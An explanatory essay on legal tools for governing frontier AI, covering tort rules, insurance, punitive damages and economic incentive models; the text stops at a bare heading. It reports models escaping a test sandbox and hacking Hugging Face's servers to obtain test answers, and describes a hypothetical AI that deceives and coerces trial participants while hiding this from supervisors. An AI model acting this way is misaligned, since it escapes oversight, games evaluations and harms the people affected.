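# Strict liability, transparency requirements and capability monitoring as governance tools for advanced AI

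## What strict liability, transparency duties and capability monitoring are

Scholars and legislators have proposed strict liability, transparency requirements and capability monitoring as ways to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. A transparency requirement is a legal duty to publish information about a model, its risks or its developer's safeguards, to report that information, or to let others inspect it. Capability monitoring means repeatedly measuring what models can do and giving the results to someone able to act on them. Governments can also take a precautionary approach, using licences, pauses or bans to restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it does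 harm. They often require a firm that wants to carry out the activity to show that it is safe.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The developer of a model is the firm that trains it or decides to release it. The developer earns the revenue from a capable model, while much of the risk falls on people who never bought the model, used it or agreed to its release. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, uses the example of a system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon. The developer would bear none of the victims' losses unless a law required it to. Economists call such a cost to others a negative externality. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that AI development also benefits people who pay the developer nothing, so a rule that charges developers for all the harm may discourage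 some useful work. They add that one company's lax practices can weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful.

Developers also know more about the risk than anyone else. They hold the test results and employ most of the leading experts. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on systemic risks in frontier AI development, describes their practices as often highly opaque. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that society therefore relies heavily on developers to discover and understand the dangers. But their knowledge is limited too, because a little more training or some added software can improve a model's performance considerably, and people may discover the best ways to draw out a capability only after release.

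### From training to release

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. In a frontier model, the function consists of a vast array of numbers called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Developers start with roughly random weights and feed in text, much of it from the internet. A learning algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this until the predictions become reliable. After this pre-training, the model can continue a sequence of words but do little else.

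Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples to teach it a skill or to make it refuse certain requests. In reinforcement learning, they give it problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and strengthen the patterns of reasoning that led to correct answers. They may also connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal, so that it can carry out a series of actions as well as produce text. The weights remain largely opaque even to the engineers who trained them, so neither a court nor a regulator can tell what the model will do by inspecting them.

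Many developers first put a new model to work inside the company, mainly to speed up their own AI research. No customer has touched the model at this stage, yet it can already harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, with safeguards reduced, when the models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Most existing and proposed AI regulations would not have applied, because external deployment is what triggers them, as Weil notes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*

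Developers offer most frontier models to the public as hosted services. The developer keeps control of the weights, and users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software use the model. The developer can watch for suspicious use, check a customer's identity, correct a flaw or cut off access. These protections are imperfect, but Ramakrishnan considers them substantial.

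Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download the model and, with modest technical skill, retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall it. Release also lets independent researchers examine the model's inner workings, which an API generally does not allow, and it may reduce the market power of a few large firms. Developers can also widen access in stages. Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly. Theft also releases the weights, without the developer's consent.

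Several parties may have handled a model by the time it does harm. A fine-tuner adapts the developer's model for a particular purpose. A deployer puts it to use in a product or service, whether or not it trained the model. A user gives it instructions, and a bystander may be harmed without having dealt with the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that fine-tunes a developer's model weights to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and a patient is misdiagnosed, both the university and the developer contributed to the injury, and the law has to determine which of them pays. One firm can also fill several roles, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, where it was developer, deployer and user. A California statute on defences in AI lawsuits refers to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" a system. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*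 interprets this wording as covering the entire supply chain.

### One accident under three rules

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The claim does not depend on a contract, so a stranger can bring it. In the United States, state judges have developed most of this law case by case, though legislatures can change it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* calls tort liability "ambient", meaning that it applies unless a statute excludes it.

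Suppose a construction company blasts rock for a tunnel. It has surveyed the site, used the right charge and cleared the area, but a stone flies farther than anyone expected and breaks the arm of a woman in her garden. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $50,000.

Under negligence, she must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Courts judge reasonable care by precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry custom. The company was careful here, so she recovers nothing. She would win if it had skipped the survey and a survey would have prevented the accident. The inquiry is usually narrow. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court considers whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to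 others.

Under strict liability, the company pays the $50,000 however careful it was. American law applies this rule to blasting because it is an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning one that stays highly dangerous even when people do it carefully. The rule also covers keeping wild animals. The woman still has to prove that the blast caused her injury, and the injury has to come from the danger that puts blasting in this category. If one of the company's trucks had run over her foot, she would have to prove negligence. A company that was provably careless pays under either rule, so the choice of rule changes the result only when the company was careful, or was careless but nobody can prove it.

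Under products liability, the woman would instead sue the manufacturer of the explosives, and the question would be whether its product was defective. If the detonator left the factory without meeting the manufacturer's own specifications, the manufacturer is liable even if its quality control was good. If she objects to the detonator's design, she generally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and if she objects to the instructions, she has to show that the warnings were inadequate. On the facts above, the detonator worked as intended, and the manufacturer owes nothing. Courts made products liability strict from the middle of the twentieth century because injured people struggled to prove a manufacturer's negligence, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the rules on design and warnings have since drifted back towards a negligence standard.

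Sometimes two firms share responsibility for one injury. Under joint and several liability, the woman could collect the whole $50,000 from either firm, which matters if one is bankrupt. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests that a strict liability rule for AI might make the company hosting a model and the model's user jointly and severally liable.

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only one of the three rules that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

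### Rules that act before harm and rules that act after it

Lawyers distinguish *ex ante* rules, which apply before any harm, from *ex post* rules, which apply afterward. Van der Merwe and colleagues identify three points at which the law can act on a developer. A regulator can require certain safety practices. It can punish a firm that fails to follow them, even if nobody has been injured. After an injury, a court can order the firm to pay damages. The instruments fit into this sequence roughly as follows.

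| Instrument | When it acts | What sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause | Before training or release | A decision that the activity is too dangerous, permanently or for now |
| Licence | Before the step that needs permission | The developer's application to a regulator |
| Capability monitoring | During development and after release | A new model, or a date in a testing schedule |
| Transparency requirement | Before release, at fixed intervals, or after an incident | A release, a reporting date or an incident |
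| Strict liability | After harm | An injury and a claim for compensation |

These tools are harder to classify than a table makes them look. Courts award damages after harm, but supporters of liability want it because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Monitoring can become a form of restriction if a law attaches consequences to a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which further safeguards apply. Compulsory liability insurance can also act as a restriction. Weil, who favours it, describes it as something of a hybrid, because a developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor cover the risk with its own capital could not deploy its model.

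### What each instrument depends on

For liability to work, the defendant must have enough money to pay for the harm. A firm worth $10 billion loses everything in an accident that causes $10 billion in damage and can lose no more in one that causes $1 trillion, so the threat of damages gives it no additional reason to prevent the larger accident. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. The victim must also be able to trace the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Some harms, such as election interference, give no individual an obvious claim.

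A transparency requirement depends on developers looking for risks and reporting them truthfully. Fear of lawsuits can discourage them from looking, because a company that investigates and documents a danger creates a record that a plaintiff may later use to prove negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that legislatures could address this by requiring the investigation, by counting it in the developer's favour, or by replacing negligence with strict liability for certain risks. Ramakrishnan, one of the three, was more pessimistic in 2026. He argues that no change to the liability rules can adequately remove the problem, and that outside experts or officials with power to check on developers must counteract it.

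Capability monitoring achieves little unless its measurements are accurate and reach someone with the authority to act on them. A low score on a test of hacking skill may mean that the model cannot hack, or that the testers failed to find the prompts, tools or extra training that would have brought out the skill.

Licences and other prior restrictions require a regulator able to set the conditions and keep them current. That is hard when the top technical experts work for the companies being regulated, and Ramakrishnan names limited regulatory competence and industry capture as risks. Weil doubts that any regulator could write rules that ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. He also notes that every approach, including liability, depends at least implicitly on an estimate of the size of the risk.

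### Combining the instruments

Governments can use these tools together. Civil aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production all operate under both regulation and tort law. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so a rule that applies before harm occurs can make a later claim easier to prove. Disclosure can supply evidence that only the defendant would otherwise have, and capability measurements could help set how much insurance a developer must carry. A legislature can also offer a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions, though van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this weakens the incentive to do more than the conditions require. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a panel summary by the research organisation RAND, reports that participants proposed six tools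 together, including sector rules, safe harbours and the courts.

The dispute is largely about which instrument to rely on most, and the evidence has not settled it. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 US-based experts because the effectiveness of the available measures remains uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, and they give tort law a secondary role. Weil would rely mainly on strict liability and use other measures to fill the gaps, although he accepts that models may need approval before release, as drugs do, if small accidents rarely precede large ones. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the basis of tort law for AI, says it is urgent to regulate before harm occurs, and would keep the courts as a backstop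 in case regulators fail.

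## What economic models predict about strict liability

Economists judge a liability rule by how it changes a firm's behaviour before an accident. In the standard model, a firm chooses an amount x to spend on care. An accident costs other people h and happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. The firm should keep adding precautions as long as another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm.

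### Care and activity

Suppose a blasting company could cause an injury that costs a bystander $50,000. With no precautions, the chance of injury is 10%. A site survey costs $1,000 and lowers it to 4%. Also laying heavy mats over the rock brings the total cost to $2,500 and lowers the chance to 2%.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Expected harm | Cost to society | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence, if courts require the survey |
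|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Survey | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Survey and mats | $2,500 | $1,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 | $2,500 |

Under strict liability, the company's expected costs equal society's, so it does the survey and leaves out the mats. Under negligence, it pays for an accident only if it skipped the survey, so the survey is again its cheapest choice. The company takes the same care under both rules, but the remaining $2,000 of expected harm falls on the company under strict liability and on bystanders under negligence.

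This difference affects how often the company blasts. Suppose a job is worth $2,500 to it before safety and accident costs. Under negligence, it spends $1,000 on the survey, keeps $1,500 and takes the job, although the job costs society $3,000. Under strict liability, it would lose $500, so it would turn the job down. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, makes this argument in a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes. A correctly set negligence standard can produce the right level of care, but only strict liability also limits how much of the activity a firm does. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call it negligent. A driver who had to pay for every injury would take the detour only if he valued it more than the added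 risk to others.

For an AI developer, care includes testing, safeguards and monitoring. Activity includes how many models it trains, whether it releases them and how many customers it serves. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects the narrow negligence inquiry to cover only care. Courts would check whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

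Weil also thinks strict liability gives developers a reason to look for better precautions. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the legal standard gains nothing in court by inventing a safer method. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so it saves money whenever it prevents one. Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they have to measure the harm but not decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

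Ramakrishnan disagrees that negligence is this narrow. He argues that a court can treat the release of a dangerous model as careless in itself. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, which held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges tolerate the scenic drive because social norms accept it, but Ramakrishnan sees no such norm for releasing a system that has a significant chance of behaving dangerously in ways its developer cannot predict.

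If he is right, negligence law can apply to the decision to release a model, but part of Shavell's problem would remain. Once a court accepts that a release was reasonable, the developer is not liable for the remaining risk, so it has no legal reason to consider that risk when deciding how many copies to run or how many customers to take on.

A tax could also make a firm pay for the harm it is likely to cause. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil contrasts AI with carbon dioxide. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can tax emissions by the ton, but a victim of climate change could never trace an injury to one emitter. He thinks victims of AI will often be able to identify the system that hurt them, but that there is no standard unit of AI risk to tax. A tax on a model's size, for example, would charge careful and careless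 developers the same amount.

### Benefits that developers cannot collect

The model so far includes harm to outsiders but not benefits to them. Keith Hylton, in a 2008 article on which Ramakrishnan draws, showed why this omission matters when choosing a liability rule.

Suppose a release would earn a developer $30 million and bring $50 million of benefits to people who pay it nothing, but would cause $40 million of expected harm even with good care. Society would gain $40 million overall. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million, so it would withhold the model. Under negligence it would release the model, because it took good care and would not be liable for the harm. Without the outside benefits, the release would cost society $10 million, and only strict liability would prevent it.

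Ramakrishnan expects the outside benefits of AI to be large, because foundation models, the broadly trained models at the core of frontier systems, have uses as general as those of computers or the internet. The same breadth makes misuse hard to foresee and insure. He imagines a beginner who learns programming so well from a model that he can break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal its contents. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft, even though the model had only taught programming well. He also considers a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse far too often. It may also avoid consumer chatbots altogether and sell to businesses, where it would face fewer claims.

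One reply from supporters of strict liability dates to 1880, when an English court reasoned that if the earnings from a dangerous machine cannot cover the damage it does, the machine is bad for the public and its use should stop. Shavell's reply is more favourable to innovation. He would combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Weil likewise favours grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit others, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He describes letting developers avoid paying for the risks they create as a poorly targeted subsidy. In his view, it makes sense only if liability would prevent more benefit than harm to others, and if the government has no more precise way to reward that benefit.

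Ramakrishnan answers that no realistic subsidy would be precise enough. Suppose a user asks a model for code that is usually harmless but that a criminal could misuse. Answering earns the developer one cent, gives the public another ten cents of benefit and creates two cents of expected harm. Society gains nine cents, but under strict liability the developer loses one, so it has a reason to make the model refuse. A billion-dollar grant would not change this, because the developer would keep the grant whether or not the model answered. Only a payment of more than one cent for each such answer would help. A legislature would need great expertise to design such payments for a technology with so many uses, and Ramakrishnan thinks it unlikely to try.

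A government could instead reimburse developers after they lose in court. Ramakrishnan regards this as, in effect, a public compensation scheme, and sees little reason to make victims win a lawsuit before they are paid.

A narrower rule might avoid much of the problem. A legislature could apply strict liability only to harm from exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exempt the programming tutor. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. Models become more dangerous as they progress from finding flaws in simple software, to finding flaws in sophisticated software, to attacking critical infrastructure on their own, but he sees no natural dividing line between these stages. The balance of benefits can also change, because once attackers have powerful hacking models, the open release of another may help defenders more than it helps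 criminals.

These examples show the direction of the effect but not its size, and they are strongest where a person misuses an ordinary capability. Ramakrishnan accepts that his objection largely does not apply to strict liability for obvious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. Behaviour that bad is strong evidence of carelessness, so strict liability and negligence would usually give the same result. He also concedes that negligence can suppress useful features, because courts make mistakes and developers must pay for lawsuits even when they win. He relies on judges to limit this problem by dismissing weak claims early.

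### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

The model has to change when a developer is judgment-proof. Under strict liability, a developer with assets worth A minimises x + p(x) × min(h, A), where min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and its assets.

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 2% with no safety regime, 1% with a basic regime costing $10 million, 0.5% with an advanced regime costing $50 million, and 0.1% with a comprehensive regime costing $200 million. He does not calculate the resulting costs, but they can be worked out from these figures.

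| Safety regime | Cost of care | Risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic regime, although society would want the comprehensive one. Upgrading to the advanced regime would cost the developer another $40 million but reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million, because it counts a $200 billion disaster as a $5 billion one.

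Suppose a court applies negligence and treats the advanced regime as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. Stopping at the basic regime has an expected cost of $60 million, so complying is cheaper. But if the court requires the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million while the basic regime still has an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer ignores the standard and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. With these figures, the developer would ignore any standard that costs more than $60 million.

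Whether a developer takes more care under strict liability or negligence depends on its wealth. With between $4 billion and $8 billion in assets, it would meet a negligence standard set at the advanced regime but would choose the basic regime under strict liability. It would need more than $37.5 billion to choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, but $30 billion would be enough for it to meet a negligence standard set at that regime. However, a very rich developer can take more care under strict liability if courts set the negligence standard too low. With $40 billion in assets, it would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability but only the advanced regime if courts required no more than that.

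Ramakrishnan's own claim is more general than this calculation because he does not assume a standard that everyone knows in advance. He argues that each added precaution improves the developer's chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, so the developer has a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. The strength of this incentive depends on how closely the developer expects the court's idea of reasonable care to follow the reductions in risk.

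His argument works well for the advanced regime. If a jury would certainly find the basic regime negligent, the developer would move to the advanced regime as long as it saw less than a 40% chance that a jury would find that one negligent too. For the comprehensive regime, the incentive is in the right direction but far too weak. Even guaranteed complete immunity would not be worth $200 million to a developer that can limit its expected cost to $60 million.

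Another of his examples supports the claim better. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other, and the more destructive release is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the less destructive release may help its defence. If the developer is worth $500 billion, every ten-percentage-point fall in the chance of a negligence verdict saves it an expected $500 million. This saving could well outweigh the extra profit.

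Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell executives that good safety practice offers some protection against bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyer has no such argument, and business staff and programmers may have more influence over the company's decisions. He also warns that a developer awaiting judgment for a ruinous harm it has already caused may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it expects to lose everything anyway. Negligence reduces this danger somewhat, but he does not think either rule gives developers enough reason to prevent harms of this size.

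### Compulsory insurance

Weil agrees that ordinary compensation fails when the harm is too large to pay for. He would keep strict liability but add compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. Harvard College (2026) listed the same combination in its notice of his talk that February.

The amount of insurance required would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. As Weil explained on AXRP, a regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and set the coverage accordingly.

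In the model, insurance puts more money at stake than the developer's own assets. If the developer and its insurer in the example above were together liable for up to $10 billion, and the premium matched the risk, the developer's expected cost would be $200 million with no safety regime, $110 million with the basic regime, $100 million with the advanced regime and $210 million with the comprehensive regime. It would choose the advanced regime, one step up from its choice without insurance. It would choose the comprehensive regime if their combined liability exceeded $37.5 billion, which is still less than the full $200 billion harm.

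Even $37.5 billion may be more than insurers will provide. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, the largest existing policies were for about $10 billion, which would compensate for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. His original paper assumed that insurers could cover harms of up to $1 trillion. In the interview he suggested starting with a low limit and raising it for any developer that could prove it had bought more cover.

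Insurance could also restrain a developer that underestimates the danger. If its leaders do not believe AI could cause a catastrophe, the threat of paying damages will not worry them. An insurer has more reason to be cautious, because it loses money when it sets premiums too low. But the premium must depend on the developer's precautions. If every developer paid the same premium, none would save money by improving its safety practices, and insurance would weaken the incentive that liability is meant to create.

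### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would use punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim has lost, to address harms too large to insure. No court could collect enough after such a catastrophe. He therefore wants courts to act after a near miss, a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, and charge developers for having run the risk while they can still pay.

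Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each suffer a loss of $100,000, so their compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the participants, giving each $20 million in punitive damages.

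He sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm, at the time of training or deployment, from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensation for the actual injury.
- CT is the total expected harm that the defendant could compensate.
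- EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- EA is the average of this elasticity across all the harms that the defendant could compensate.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by 10%, it is 0.2. In the drug trial, with EP equal to EA, the formula gives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) × 1, or $20 million per participant. If EP were a fifth of EA, each participant would receive $4 million. The largest awards therefore go to people whose injuries were closely connected to the catastrophic risk, so developers have the strongest reason to prevent that kind of accident.

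To estimate N, Weil would have evaluators examine the ways the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was able to do it and the chance that it would do it if able. They would then multiply these chances by the harm and add up the results. The total would be a minimum, since the evaluators might have overlooked other possibilities. The jury would use only what the developer knew or should have known when it acted.

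The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that would leave less to a jury's discretion. Punitive damages would increase with the number of items that apply from a list of warning signs. Weil told AXRP that he found the formula fairly arbitrary and that many of the items were matters of degree.

One objection to Weil's formula is that nobody can estimate N or the elasticities reliably. He accepts that this is difficult, but told AXRP that juries could make large errors as long as they did not consistently err in one direction. This defence is weakened by the fact that a developer can pay no more than it owns. Awards that are much too high would not fully offset awards that are much too low, so developers would pay too little on average even if juries' estimates were right on average.

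The formula is also harder to apply when near misses are rare. It divides by the total *expected* compensable harm, but Weil suggests estimating this from the harm that the system has actually done, which can be very different. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that the drug trial would go wrong in this way. Before deployment, the prospect of a $2 billion award would have cost the developer an expected $200 million, a tenth of the catastrophic harm it was risking. The expected compensable harm would have been $1 million, a tenth of the actual $10 million, so the formula would give each participant $200 million. The total would be $20 billion, twice the amount that Weil thought insurers would cover. If a near miss is unlikely enough, the award becomes too large to collect, just as compensation for the catastrophe would be.

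Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that some dangers may give no warning at all. He told AXRP that the scheme can work without developers experiencing a near miss, but they must expect that one is likely before any catastrophe. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a large one less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and says the elasticity term therefore needs heavy weight. That answer is sound in principle, but it puts the most weight on one of the quantities juries would find hardest to estimate.

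Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding them and are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued years ago for setting punitive damages high enough to make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil told AXRP that he would not count on courts to adopt his version either, though a legislature could. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also discusses legislation that would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

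### Incentives to test, keep records and disclose

The standard model assumes that the developer knows p(x) and that victims can prove what injured them. Much of the evidence for both comes from the developer's own tests and records. Let t be the chance that a victim can trace an injury to the developer's model and prove it. Under strict liability, a developer that can afford to pay damages has an expected cost of x + t × p(x)h. The developer can reduce this cost by making accidents less likely or harder to trace.

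Suppose a model exposes the public to $20 million of expected harm. A test costing $1 million would find a flaw and let the developer cut the harm to $10 million, leaving society $9 million better off. Victims could prove their case 30% of the time without the test records and 90% of the time with them. Testing would therefore raise the developer's expected damages from $6 million to $9 million. Since the developer must also pay for the test, it is $4 million better off not testing. Wendy Wagner described this kind of incentive in a 1997 article on toxic products, which Ramakrishnan cites. The law makes victims prove what caused their illness, so a manufacturer can benefit from not studying whether its product is harmful.

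In other dangerous industries, regulators can require companies to test and report. The United States has no comparable system for AI developers, so Ramakrishnan thinks their balance of incentives is probably worse.

Strict liability gives developers one less reason to avoid keeping records, since victims no longer have to prove carelessness. But Ramakrishnan notes that a memo showing the developer knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages or a larger jury award for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation also becomes more damaging under strict liability, because it may be all the victim needs to prove.

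The same incentive affects how a developer releases a model. If criminals attack someone through a hosted service, the developer's logs may show which model they used. If they run downloaded weights on their own computers, the developer has no such logs, and the victim may never be able to prove which model was involved. Open release can therefore expose the developer to less liability while putting the public at greater risk. This is true under both strict liability and negligence, but Ramakrishnan argues that negligence counteracts the incentive, because a court may find that the developer had no good reason to choose the more dangerous form of release. However, a victim who cannot connect the attack to the model loses under negligence too.

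*Catastrophic Liability* draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation and transparency reduce the liability of responsible developers. In the economic model, this holds mainly under negligence, where proof of careful testing can defeat a claim. Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was, so records help it only with punitive damages and other awards that depend on its conduct.

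Negligence suits may also bring out more information once a case has begun, as Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in a 2022 article that Ramakrishnan discusses. A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to investigate the company's precautions, its internal debates and the risks it knowingly accepted. The findings can damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan also cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that investigations in private lawsuits had directly helped to start some car recalls. Under strict liability, a plaintiff can win without this work and so has less reason to do it.

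Ramakrishnan thinks the argument has merit but does not justify making every case hard to prove. If a model has plainly malfunctioned, he would let a jury infer negligence from that alone, partly because he thinks it unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He expects many plaintiffs to investigate anyway, since evidence of serious misconduct can increase their damages. Early complaints against OpenAI support this expectation by alleging that it cut safety testing short, though these allegations are not findings.

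Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could strengthen the financial incentive to investigate harms. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not arranged such investigations could be personally liable.

In the testing example, the developer would run the test if skipping it meant paying damages of more than about 1.7 times the harm in each case it lost. This assumes that 30% of harms lead to a successful claim when the developer hasn't tested. If only 3% did, as might happen with downloaded weights, the damages would have to be almost 17 times the harm.

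## Whether courts would apply strict liability to frontier AI

Negligence is the default rule in the United States, so a judge who wanted to make AI developers strictly liable without new legislation would have to apply an existing category of strict liability. The two main candidates are abnormally dangerous activities and products liability.

Products liability depends on whether software counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that most courts did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Ramakrishnan cites recent decisions on both sides. In 2023 a federal court in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, but a California state court disagreed that year and allowed only negligence claims to proceed. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In Garcia, a federal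 trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product at an early stage of the lawsuit.

### The tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

American judges often rely on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of case law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. The Restatements bind a court only if it chooses to follow them. Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. There is no authoritative ruling on how these factors apply to a frontier model, but a court might reason roughly as follows.

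| Factor | Training and internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| The activity carries a high degree of risk | Training alone rarely hurts outsiders, but a model under test can attack their computers | The risk depends on what the model can do and who can use it |
| The harm is likely to be great | It could be, if the model can attack infrastructure by itself | It could be, if the model can help a novice make a biological weapon |
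| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Isolation and monitoring help, but developers cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour | A developer can cut off a hosted model's users but cannot recall downloaded weights |
| The activity is not in common usage | Few firms train frontier models | Few firms release them, but a great many people use them |
| The activity is inappropriate to its location | This matters little, except perhaps for tests on a poorly isolated network | This matters little, since a model works the same way anywhere |
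| The danger outweighs the value to the community | The benefits of research are real but hard to measure | The wide benefits of general-purpose models count against strict liability |

A judge weighs these factors together. Section 20 of the Third Restatement replaces them with two conditions that an activity must meet. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's social value is no longer a separate factor, which helps plaintiffs. But common usage, only one consideration under the older test, is now enough to rule out strict liability.

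### The case for including frontier AI

Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that frontier development could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, because only a few firms do it and the risks might become unusually large. Weil compares it to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. He acknowledges that applying the category to software development would significantly extend existing law, though he thinks it fits the reasons for having the category. Renee Henson defended strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI in a 2024 law review article, which Ramakrishnan cites.

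Weil's argument is strongest on the third factor, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, he argues that some failures come from emergent behaviour, which appears in a trained model without anyone having designed it. If current science can neither predict nor prevent such a failure, reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. A developer that made this point in defence against a negligence claim would be supplying evidence for strict liability.

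The evidence of danger is also growing. Ramakrishnan notes OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But a court would still need to decide how likely that capability was to lead to harm. Explosives have a long history of accidents, while there is no publicly known case of a successful biological attack that AI made possible.

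### Why courts might refuse

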